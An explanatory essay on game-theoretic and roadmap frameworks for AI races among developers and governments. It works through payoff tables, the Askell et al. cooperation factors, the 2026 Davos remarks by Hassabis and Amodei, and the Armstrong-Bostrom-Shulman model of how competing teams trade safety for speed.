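# Frameworks for mapping AI races: competition, cooperation, the spread of values, and incentives among developers and governments

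## What is an AI race, and what must a map of one show?

An AI race is a contest in which several actors each gain by reaching advanced AI first and can speed up by taking fewer precautions. The actors may be research teams, companies, alliances or governments. Their goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as a competent person, or the more powerful systems that could follow from it. Precautions take time because a developer (a company or laboratory that builds AI systems) has to test a model before release, study how to control it, and sometimes delay or abandon a project. A developer that does less of this can overtake its rivals, but if its system then fails badly, the harm may reach the rivals and the public as well.

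Researchers have described AI races with diagrams of possible futures and with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams that compete to build the first AI and can skimp on safety to finish sooner. Two workshops in 2017 used diagrams. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that by September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, had called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies had voiced support.

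### Races and ordinary competition

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines a technological race as one in which each company values first place most, second place less, and third place less still. Most competition to launch a product does not fit this definition. Being first may bring patents, customers who find it hard to switch, and an early claim on scarce chips, data and researchers. But the benefit may be small, because a late entrant can build on the pioneer's research and knows more about the market. The paper cites work arguing that these advantages often outweigh the pioneer's. If the same holds for AI, developers gain less from speed and have less reason to cut corners for it.

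A reward for being first does not by itself make a race dangerous. Drug companies also want to reach the market early, yet they do not compete by dropping safety trials. Askell and colleagues attributed this to regulation, liability law and customers, which together make a company pay for its own safety failures. They judged these pressures weaker for AI because buyers cannot easily tell how safe a system is, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it, and little regulation aimed at AI existed in 2019. They did not want companies to stop competing. Two developers can agree on a minimum of safety work and still compete in research and for customers.

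The EA Forum's *AI race*, a reference entry on a discussion site, gives a stricter definition: a contest with a "winner-take-all" structure, in which the first team gets all or most of the benefits. It adds that some writers keep the term for military rivalry. The winner-take-all definition is narrower than necessary. As Askell and colleagues point out, AI development may have no finishing line, only a lead that companies keep trying to hold, and even a moderate advantage for the leader is enough to make rushing attractive.

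*Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 research agenda by Han, Pereira and Lenaerts, contrasts AI with two better-studied dangers, climate change and nuclear weapons. Models of climate change mostly concern countries unwilling to make sacrifices for a goal they all share, whereas the winner of an AI race would gain a large advantage over everyone else. An unsafe AI would also directly endanger its builder, while nuclear arsenals generally pose no direct danger to the states that own them.

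### The workshops and the prize

GoodAI, an AI company in Prague, founded the AI Roadmap Institute to study and compare routes towards human-level AI. On 29 May 2017 the institute brought six people to GoodAI's office to ask how AGI research could avoid becoming a race in which developers neglect safety to deploy faster. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) reports that the group spent its time scoping the problem, listing the actors and drawing example roadmaps.

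A larger group met in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, with participants from Cambridge, Peking University, the University of Tokyo and several companies. In their report on the meeting, Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership add a worry missing from the Prague question, that even a safe AGI might benefit only a chosen few. The participants also had doubts about the word "avoidance". Competition can spur effort, and some thought it better to guide a race than to try to prevent one. The report sets the goal that "it needs to be okay to come second in the race", which also serves as a test of whether a contest has become dangerous.

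GoodAI then opened the question to the public through a prize contest. *Solving the AI Race* reports that the contest ran from 18 January to 18 May 2018 and drew 194 registrations from 41 countries and 59 submissions. A panel scored the shortlisted entries from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty, and six winners shared $15,000. Their proposals ranged from a theory of how states might coordinate to a guild for AI engineers. The judges concluded that none of the 59 submissions offered a complete and robust solution. One likely reason is that the entrants defined the race differently, as GoodAI's *Roadmapping the AI race to help ensure safe development of AGI* (2018) notes. Those who picture rival companies will propose self-regulation and those who picture rival states a treaty, and a jury can hardly rank the two without a shared description of who is racing and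 for what.

### Two ways of drawing a race

The Prague group used two methods. One is a timeline, read from top to bottom, in which each stage is a "state of affairs". Around each stage, the group placed the most important actors at that point, the actions open to them and the factors that raised the risk, with a shape and colour for each kind of item. The example that Afanasjeva and colleagues published covers the years before anyone has built AGI.

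The other method is a decision tree. Each node is a state of the world, and each link leading out of it is a choice by one of the main actors. GoodAI had drawn such a tree before the workshop, starting when an imaginary company, C1, builds the first AGI. GoodAI's 2018 roadmap follows C1 through three scenarios and colours the outcomes green, orange or red. In one, C1 grows anxious because rivals are still racing, deploys its AGI before the safety work is done and loses control of it. If the system then improves itself faster than people can follow, the outcome may be doomsday or an uneasy coexistence. If it improves slowly enough, the disruption pushes the affected groups, including C1, into a safety consortium. In another scenario, developers take safety seriously, and the outcome depends on whether they pool their work or keep it secret. Secrecy can lead to one company's monopoly, or to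 several AGIs whose owners fight or settle into a balance. In the remaining scenario, specialised AI develops gradually into AGI, which gives institutions time to form.

Both kinds of map depend on when the mapmaker expects AGI to arrive. Afanasjeva and colleagues suggest assigning probabilities to ranges of dates, for instance a 25% chance that it arrives within 15 years and a 75% chance that it arrives in 15 to 400 years. They also warn that actors who raise the alarm too early may lose the trust they will need later.

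The participants in Tokyo sketched two trajectories for the race as a whole. In the "winner takes all" trajectory, one actor holds a monopoly on AGI and is years ahead of everyone else. Rosa and colleagues compare this to the British Empire of 1900, when a country of 40 million people ruled about a quarter of the world's land and population. The parallel is loose, since Britain's lead grew over generations and across many technologies. In the "co-evolutionary" trajectory, many actors advance step by step at a similar level, as the Soviet Union and the United States did in early space exploration. The important difference is in the rewards, because a monopolist leaves its rivals nothing, while rivals who advance together each keep a share that depends on the distance between them.

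In 2017 the participants worked on the assumption that developers were competing over specialised AI, and that a widely recognised winner-takes-all race might be about 15 years away. The rhetoric of such a race, at least, came sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the American president's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

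### The parts of a map

The roadmaps show actors, actions and states of affairs. For readers to work out what the actors will do, a map must also show the actors' payoffs, what they know, the levels at which they are nested, such as companies within countries, and a rule for how their behavior changes. An invented example shows what each part contributes. Company A builds AI in one country, company B builds it in another, and the two governments are rivals.

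The map starts with the two companies as its actors. Other people have a stake in the race but can't act in it. Participants in Tokyo counted future generations among these stakeholders, and a map can include them only as people who gain or lose from the race.

Each company can either be careful or hurry. Han and colleagues start from the same two choices, which they label SAFE and UNSAFE, and then allow any degree of precaution in between. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm picks a speed between zero and one at every moment. It can race (develop at full speed), pause, or pace itself (develop at the rate safety work advances). In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making models more capable.

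Payoffs attach a number to each way the contest can end. Let a safe win be worth 100 to a company and a disaster 0. A safe win by the rival is worth only 20, because each side fears what the other state would do with the lead; some people, as Rendall and colleagues note, believe the country that gets AGI first could dominate the world. If both companies behave alike, each has an even chance of finishing first. A company that hurries against a careful rival wins nine times in ten. The probability of disaster is 5% if both are careful, 20% if one hurries and 40% if both do. With p for the probability of disaster and w for a company's chance of finishing first, its expected payoff is

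(1 − p) × [100w + 20(1 − w)].

When both companies are careful, each gets 0.95 × 60 = 57. If only one hurries, it gets 0.8 × 92 = 73.6 and its rival gets 0.8 × 28 = 22.4.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A 57, B 57 | A 22.4, B 73.6 |
| A hurries | A 73.6, B 22.4 | A 36, B 36 |

Information covers what each company knows when it moves. In this case both know the table, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. Real developers can try out a rival's released models but not those it has yet to release. Fudenberg and Koh include this gap in one version of their model, where a firm's new capabilities stay hidden from its rival for a fixed time. A full map would therefore record transparency (how quickly and accurately the actors can observe each other's progress and conduct) and trust (an actor's estimate of the probability that a rival will reciprocate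 restraint).

### Nash equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. In symbols, if s* is the full set of choices and uᵢ is actor i's payoff, then for every actor i and every other choice sᵢ open to it,

uᵢ(sᵢ*, s₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ*),

where s₋ᵢ* stands for what everyone else is doing.

The only equilibrium in the table is for both companies to hurry. If both are careful, A can raise its payoff from 57 to 73.6 by hurrying. If only B hurries, A can go from 22.4 to 36 by hurrying too, and the same is true for B if only A hurries. When both hurry, a company that turned careful would drop from 36 to 22.4, so neither changes, and each gets 36 when both could have had 57. This can be an equilibrium because the definition only rules out gains a company could make by changing alone. The companies would gain by changing together, but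 each would then be tempted to change back. Trust cannot solve this, because hurrying gives A a higher payoff whatever it expects B to do.

Game theorists call this arrangement a prisoner's dilemma. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a similar table to present the case for racing before arguing against it. They caution that only the order of the payoffs in such a table matters. A different order gives a different game, such as a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to be careful if it is confident enough that the other will be.

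Raising one number in the invented case can turn the race back into ordinary competition. That number is v, the value to each company of its rival winning safely, which has been 20 so far. Against a careful rival, being careful is the better choice once 0.95 × (50 + 0.5v) exceeds 0.8 × (90 + 0.1v), which happens when v passes about 62. Against a hurrying rival, the threshold is about 52. At v = 80, then, each company does best by being careful whatever the other does, and mutual care is the only equilibrium. The technology is as dangerous as before, and a company that hurries against a careful rival still wins nine times in ten, but coming second is now tolerable.

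### Nested actors and changing conduct

Governments can change the payoffs in the table. Suppose Company A's government imposes a fine worth 20 for hurrying. Company A now does better by being careful, whether Company B is careful (57 against 53.6) or hurries (22.4 against 16). Company B pays no fine and still hurries. The risk of disaster falls from 40% to 20%, but A will probably lose the race. If both governments impose the fine, both companies are careful and each gets 57. Whether the governments will do so is a separate game with its own payoffs. Rendall and colleagues include war among the dangers of a race between states, which a table for companies doesn't cover. Askell and colleagues add that a government acting alone faces another difficulty, because AI companies can often move to another country.

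Companies are also made up of teams and individuals. A company hurries because a manager sets a launch date, a team shortens its tests and an engineer decides not to object. Rosa and colleagues saw similar obstacles to cooperation among team members, teams, companies and governments, and thought that passing on values mattered at every level. Treating a company as a single actor that wants only profit is therefore a simplification. Askell and colleagues use it as a worst case, and warn that it can come true if people keep assuming it.

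The last part of a map is a rule for how actors change their conduct. Under one such rule, each actor repeatedly picks its best reply to what the other is doing. If both start out careful, A switches to haste to get 73.6, B follows to raise its payoff from 22.4 to 36, and neither then gains by switching back. Fudenberg and Koh assume more foresight. In their equilibrium, neither firm can gain by deviating after any possible course of events, taking into account everything that will follow. Han and colleagues use a less demanding rule from evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when actors copy those that do better. Under that rule, B only needs to see that A did better by hurrying and do the same. With two companies and this table, copying and best replies each lead both companies to hurry, but with many developers the two rules can lead to different outcomes.

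### Diagrams and equations

A tree like GoodAI's can include events that nobody knows how to quantify. New actors can appear halfway through, a consortium can form, and on one branch C1 leaves the Earth. An official or a journalist can look at the drawing and point out who is missing. But the tree doesn't explain why actors take one branch rather than another. C1 deploys its AGI early because it is "anxious", and the drawing doesn't show whether a calmer company would have done the same, or how large a reward would have persuaded C1 to wait. GoodAI acknowledges this gap, naming the right incentives to cooperate at each point as one of the biggest remaining challenges.

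An equation can answer questions of that kind, sometimes against intuition. On a diagram, a laboratory that halves its research effort looks as if it should take twice as long. Gan works this out for a hypothetical laboratory that needs 18 months to go from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with half its computing power on research. With Gan's assumed values, the number of months T needed at a research share of x per cent satisfies

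2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Setting x to 25 gives about 22 months, a delay of only four months. The delay is short partly because the laboratory's stock of chips doubles every six months whatever it does, so a slower laboratory has more chips when it reaches each later stage. In the model, halving the computing power spent on research also slows research by less than a third. These values describe a scenario and are not measurements. Unlike an arrow on a map, the formula lets a critic change any of them and see how the result changes.

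To be that precise, the modeller has to leave things out. Gan holds safety effort fixed and ignores losses to anyone but the laboratories. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms and assume that safety research advances at a steady rate whatever the firms do. In their model a disaster ends both firms' profits for good, and in the table above it is a zero. In GoodAI's tree a disaster is a node with further branches, and on one of them C1 and the people it has harmed bring the system back under control.

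## Is it a race at all, and what kind of game would it be?

Some critics think "race" describes AI development badly, because there is no agreed end point and developers who fall behind keep catching up. Others think the word is dangerous, because a company or government that believes it is in a race will hurry. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) feared that both talk of a race and an actual race would lead developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and would make conflict more likely. They also accepted that the talk reflected real changes in strategy. Industry research groups were competing for a limited pool of talent, and China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI.

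### A contest with no finishing line

In July 2025 the American government published a plan called *Winning the AI Race*. In *Beyond the Space Race*, Scott, a former American diplomat, asks what there is to win. The space race had milestones that everyone could see, such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon. AI improves continually, and researchers don't agree on a definition of AGI, which is usually proposed as the finishing line. Scott thinks people may recognise AGI only gradually, so there may be no single moment when someone wins.

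Developers can still have a reason to hurry, since a lead is worth holding. Askell and colleagues cite research in which endless races of this kind tend to leave one entrenched leader, and in which a leader has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. If that is right, the risky period is when the front-runners are close together.

How long a lead lasts also matters, because a shorter lead gives less reason to cut safety to get it. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, describes a "rubber-band dynamic" in which open-source models, which anyone can download and run, repeatedly close the gap to the best models within months. Späth, who works at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, concludes that most states have no need to race, because they can get good enough AI without building a leading model. For the United States and China, though, he considers the contest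 "genuinely first-past-the-post". That is hard to reconcile with the rubber-band dynamic. If followers catch up within months, first place settles the contest only if the leader can do something decisive in those months, and nobody has shown that it could. Späth also warns that the catching up may not last, since companies are trying harder to stop others from copying their best models.

In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) use economics to argue that competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt, in which countries gain most by working together. In their account, two parties race for something that only one can enjoy and that neither can block the other from accessing. AI models are closer to the reverse. OpenAI could block users in China, and anyone can run the open models of the Chinese company DeepSeek without depriving others of them. But even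 when rivals can use the same model, only one company can have the largest market share and only one army can have the better weapons. Which game they are playing therefore depends on what each gains by being first, which can't be inferred from how easily software is shared.

### Can the word create the race?

*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in Transformer, makes the longest recent case against the word "race". It draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, and traces how American companies have used the idea of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests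 on powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI".

The Chinese plans that Transformer examined do not fit this picture well. The AI+ Initiative, China's main blueprint for AI, never mentions AGI and focuses on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to explore paths towards general AI. It also has not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a serious state project to build AGI would require. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could become self-fulfilling.

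In the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai pointed to the first line of the American plan, which announces a race for "global dominance", and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If those people lose influence at home, Americans have more reason to fear what China will build, and the two sides can push each other into a contest that neither had planned. This is a single remark, relayed by an American researcher who was in Shanghai at the time, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is.

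Others object to the picture of a race between two competitors. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) argues that it hides cooperation already under way. Turobov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies, including the G20, NATO and the African Union, and found that the bodies were converging on similar priorities, such as algorithmic accountability and data protection. Turobov does not deny that states compete. The documents are also weak evidence about racing, because a government can endorse accountability without asking any company to delay a model.

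The reply to these critics is that the actors act as if they are in a race, whatever anyone calls it. The American government restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and President Biden's senior staff told reporters that they had calculated every move to keep China from getting ahead. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, although they invest a fraction of what American companies do. The evidence is clearer among American companies. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, described his company's work to get back to the top of the leaderboards and release its models "more and more quickly", and he did not give competition with China as the reason.

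The word "race" therefore fits rival companies better than the two governments. It is harder to say whether talk of a race caused any of the conduct, because the talk and the conduct grew together. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had already seen a real change in strategy behind the rhetoric when they wrote.

### One table, three games

Whether different words could lead to different behavior depends on the payoffs. Suppose companies A and B must each choose between developing safely and racing. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

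| | B is safe | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is safe | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A earns one point more by racing than by being safe, and the same holds for B. So both race and get 2 points each, when they could have had 3 each by being safe.

Suppose that racing brings a risk of disaster that would also hit the racer, and that this risk lowers the payoff from racing against a safe rival from 4 to 2.5. A now prefers to be safe if its rival is safe, since 3 is more than 2.5, but still prefers to race if its rival races. The game has become a stag hunt, named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all take part, while each can catch a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, one in which both are safe and one in which both race.

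Which outcome the companies reach depends on trust. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being safe. Being safe is then worth 3p + 1(1 − p) to A, and racing is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Being safe is worth more when 1.5p is greater than 1, or p is above two thirds. A company that has no idea what its rival will do, and so puts p at one half, will race, even though both companies would be better off if both were safe. It expects 2.25 from racing and 2 from being safe.

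If a disaster leaves everyone with 0 and happens with probability q, the 4 becomes 4(1 − q). The game changes once q exceeds 25%, because this payoff then falls below 3. At a q of 37.5%, it is 2.5. That calculation changes only the 4, but a disaster would also hurt the company that had been safe. If the same 37.5% risk applies whenever anyone races, the 1 becomes 0.625 and the 2 becomes 1.25. A then needs a p of only five ninths, or about 56%, to be safe. A risk that affects everyone makes cooperation easier in this example because it also reduces what a company gains by racing out of distrust.

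In the third game, chicken, the payoff of 4 returns, but the danger comes mainly when both companies race. Each then gets 0 instead of 2, the worst outcome for both. A still does better by racing if its rival is safe (4 instead of 3), but it does better by giving way if its rival races (1 instead of 0). In both stable outcomes, one company races and the other gives way. Babic and Wong explain the game with a scene from the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two teenagers drive towards a cliff and the first to turn aside loses.

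In chicken, the more confident A is that B will be safe, the more tempting it is for A to race. If A thinks B will be safe with probability p, being safe is worth 1 + 2p to A and racing is worth 4p, so A should be safe only when p is below one half. Askell and colleagues note that chicken is an exception to their general advice that trust helps. Each company also has an incentive to look reckless, because a rival that believes the company will never yield does best by yielding. If neither can convince the other, there is another equilibrium in which each races with probability one half, so both race a quarter of the time.

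| Game | A races, B is safe: A gets | Both race: each gets | A should be safe when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 2 | never |
| Stag hunt | 2.5 | 2 | p is above 2/3 |
| Chicken | 4 | 0 | p is below 1/2 |

The effect of calling AI development a "race" depends partly on which game the companies are playing. Suppose two companies are in the stag hunt and each puts p at 0.7, so both choose to act safely. If a year of speeches about winning lowers p to 0.6, both will race, although no payoff has changed. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about a self-fulfilling prophecy makes sense in this game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference to p's role, because the companies would race whatever they believed about each other. The reply to the critics rests on this assumption. In chicken, a company that came to believe its rival was racing would have a reason to yield.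 Talk can do harm even in a prisoner's dilemma if it changes the payoffs, for instance by helping to defeat a law that would have punished haste.

Much therefore depends on how dangerous AI is, and developers disagree about that. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a similar division in a dynamic model. A firm continues whatever its rival does when the risk is low compared with the profit from continuing, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops.

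Two companies may be playing different games because they judge the risks differently. Suppose A takes the danger seriously and puts the payoff from racing while the other company is safe at 2.5, while B puts it at 4. B will race whatever A does. If A knows this, it will race too, because it gets 2 from racing and 1 from being safe. Both then race, although A would gladly have been safe if B were. A can't prevent this by promising to be safe, but evidence that persuaded B of the danger could. Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder when companies perceive the risks differently, because the cautious companies then fear that the less cautious ones will get ahead.

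The lack of a finishing line also affects whether companies cooperate. Suppose that A and B play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and that a company that races once will face a racing rival from then on. A company earns 3 a round by staying safe, or 4 once and 2 in every later round by racing. Staying safe earns more on average if the chance of a further round is always above one half. Askell and colleagues say that repetition can make a prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt, but that very rapid progress would have the opposite effect, since a company that expects one decisive round has no later rounds to lose. If the contest has no end, as critics say, cooperation is therefore easier, provided the companies can see what their rivals did in the previous round.

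### Five factors that favor cooperation

Askell and colleagues set out what would make a developer more willing to cooperate, by which they mean keeping up an acceptable level of safety work. They write a for the payoff when both cooperate, b for cooperating alone, c for defecting against a cooperator and d for mutual defection. In the first table above, a is 3, b is 1, c is 4 and d is 2. A developer should cooperate when

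p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

Their five factors correspond to the five quantities in this inequality.

| Factor | Meaning | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | More confidence that the other will cooperate | p rises |
| Shared upside | More to gain when both cooperate | a rises from 3 |
| Low exposure | Less to lose by cooperating alone | b rises from 1 |
| Low advantage | Less to gain by exploiting a cooperator | c falls from 4 |
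| Shared downside | More to lose when both defect | d falls from 2 |

Ordinary business pressures change several of the numbers at once. Customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b, and those who pay less for unsafe ones lower c and d. Liability for accidents also lowers c and d. But a close contest raises c, because a company only slightly ahead or behind has more to gain by defecting, and it lowers p, because the company's rivals know this. Hostility between the companies lowers b, because it makes losing to the other side worse.

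In a stag hunt, any of the five changes can help. When c is 2.5, p must exceed two thirds. Raising a or b by half a point, or lowering c or d by the same amount, reduces the required trust to one half. The companies can also give each other more reason for trust without changing the payoffs, for instance by being open about their plans and conduct.

The prisoner's dilemma is harder to escape. Trust alone doesn't help, and after a change of half a point in any one payoff, racing is still the better choice whether or not the rival races. Larger changes can turn it into a different game. If c falls below a, the game becomes a stag hunt, and mutual safety is possible for companies that trust each other. If only b and d change, so that b is above d, the game becomes chicken, and one company races while the other gives way. A government that made mutual racing much worse for both companies, but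 left a large prize for a company that raced alone, could end up with a single reckless leader. Safety is the better choice whatever the rival does only when a exceeds c and b exceeds d.

The factors also affect one another. If A knows that a new law lowers what B could gain by racing, A has more reason to trust B. B can then see that A is more likely to act safely, which raises B's trust in A. Distrust builds in the same way, so Askell and colleagues see value in some forgiveness, to keep one misread action from starting a spiral.

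They acknowledge that the table leaves out a lot. Real companies can put more or less effort into safety, and may neglect it without deciding to. An agreement to develop AI responsibly may also be so vague that nobody can say whether a company has broken it. In that case p has no clear meaning, because the two sides do not agree on what "safe" would look like.

### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

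The heads of two leading developers have described their preferences in public. At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if every other major AI company were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the longer answer, in which he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world accepted at least some minimum standards.

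In a separate conversation with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, transcribed by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said a slightly slower pace might be good but would need coordination. Amodei expected AI to match people at everything within a year or two, perhaps a little longer, while Hassabis thought five to ten years more likely. Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's timeline. When the moderator suggested he could just slow down, Amodei answered that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

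Fudenberg and Koh take such remarks to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. In the table, this means 3 is higher than the payoff from racing against a safe rival, and 2 is higher than the payoff from being safe alone. These are the preferences of a stag hunt. Describing the same week, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, because each executive would prefer to slow down but none will do it alone. That description fits both games. The difference is that if its rivals did slow down, a company would slow down too in a stag hunt but pull ahead in a prisoner's dilemma.

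Hassabis's answer comes closest to settling this but still leaves it open. Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause that everyone joined. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also advocate one, because it prefers 3 to 2, but it might still cheat once the pause began. Amodei's wish for an enforceable agreement suggests a prisoner's dilemma with China, since partners in a stag hunt have no reason to cheat once they are assured that the other side has stopped. His confidence about Hassabis suggests a stag hunt between their two companies. Amodei may be right about both, but this is his own view of the game, and it supports the chip controls he has long argued for.

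Executives also give up little by promising to act on a condition that will probably never hold. The writer Robert Wright, in a newsletter that New Savanna quotes, called Hassabis's answer "a pretty easy thing to say", because nobody expected all the other companies to agree. An executive may even gain from such a promise, because in all three games a company does better when its rival is safe, whatever the company itself plans to do. An executive who intends to race therefore has the same reason to sound cooperative as one who would keep his word. Neither Hassabis nor Anthropic's chief executive decides alone, because DeepMind belongs to Google and Anthropic has investors who may view the payoffs differently.

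Companies might race even if they sincerely prefer mutual restraint. Suppose a company will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all five of its rivals will too. If it gives each rival an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all five do is only 59%, so the company races. Chip controls would still leave OpenAI, Meta and xAI in the game, though Amodei spoke as if only two players would remain. How his or Hassabis's company responded after a rival visibly slowed down would be better evidence of the two men's preferences, but nobody had begun the pause they were discussing at Davos.

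## How does racing lead developers to take more risk?

Armstrong and colleagues built a model in which each developer can choose any level of precaution. The model can therefore show how much safety a company will give up, while a table with two choices can show only that the company will hurry. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University, published the model as a technical report in 2013, and a journal version followed in 2016. Later researchers have mostly kept its central trade-off between safety and speed while changing other assumptions.

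### Teams, scores and enmity

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works safely. The losers never finish, so their precautions have no effect.

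Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is high, capability matters much more than skipping precautions. If µ is 10, a team that drops all its precautions gains one point, while two teams' capabilities differ by more than three points on average. If µ is 0.5, the weakest possible team can beat the strongest by dropping its precautions while the other keeps them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, interprets a higher µ to mean that a firm is likely to sacrifice a smaller share of its score for a given level of safety.

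A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's safe victory would be. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins safely, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Enmity therefore measures how bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster, so it can be low even between bitter enemies if the disaster is terrible enough. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, recalled his reaction when he heard that a bomb might make the ocean explode: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Polborn (2025), an economist who quotes him in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, takes this to mean that no prospect of winning would justify any added risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, Compton's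 enmity was close to zero.

### How much safety teams give up

Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams face the same decision, so in the symmetric Nash equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

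To find that s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, because it now overtakes a rival that would have beaten it by less than ε. A win is worth s to the team, and an equally careful rival's win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The expected gain is therefore ε × se/µ.

The cost is that the team's own AI is now more likely to fail. This matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. No team wants to change its safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

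se/µ = 1/n, and therefore s = µ/(en).

If µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise each team chooses a safety level s of µ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − s. For example, with n = 2, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, s is 0.75 and the risk is 25%.

With more rivals, a team is less likely to win and suffer the consequences of its own carelessness, but a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by the same amount. Teams therefore cut safety further. With five teams, safety, s, falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%.

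### What happens when teams know more

Next, suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. A weak team rarely wins, so it loses little by making its AI less safe. The teams just above it then have to give up some safety to stay ahead, which pushes more capable teams to do the same.

Suppose there are two teams, and each team's safety is a fixed fraction k of its capability. A team with capability x beats its rival with probability x/µ, so lowering its safety by ε reduces its expected payoff by ε × x/µ. Each extra point of capability adds only 1 − k to a team's score, because its safety also rises by k. Cutting safety by ε therefore lets a team overtake a rival whose capability is up to ε/(1 − k) higher. The chance that the rival is in that range is ε/[(1 − k)µ], and overtaking it raises the team's expected payoff by e × kx. Setting the expected gain equal to the loss gives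 k = 1/(1 + e). For n teams, the safety level is s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

When there are two teams and e is 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The strongest possible team, with x = 1.5, chooses a safety level of 0.75, which both teams chose when they knew nothing, and any weaker team chooses less. The more capable team always wins, and its capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

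If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team still wins, but its safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. Suppose the lead is 0.3, e is 0.5 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team can win only by choosing a level below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so it has no reason to compete. If the leader chose a higher level, the second team could gain by competing. In general, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, again up to 1.

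When e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead. Two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5 are 0.5 apart on average, which suggests a risk of 50%. The actual risk is about 52%, because safety is complete at a lead of 1 and a larger lead can't increase it.

| What teams know | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster | Risk formula holds while µ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | en |
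| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | en − e + 1 |
| Every team's capability | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | e |

Above these limits, the risk when teams know nothing is zero. When they know only their own capability, it is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ]. When they know everything, the formula in the table gains an extra term, (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ]. At µ = 1.5, the formulas give these risks:

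| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Know their own capability | Know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
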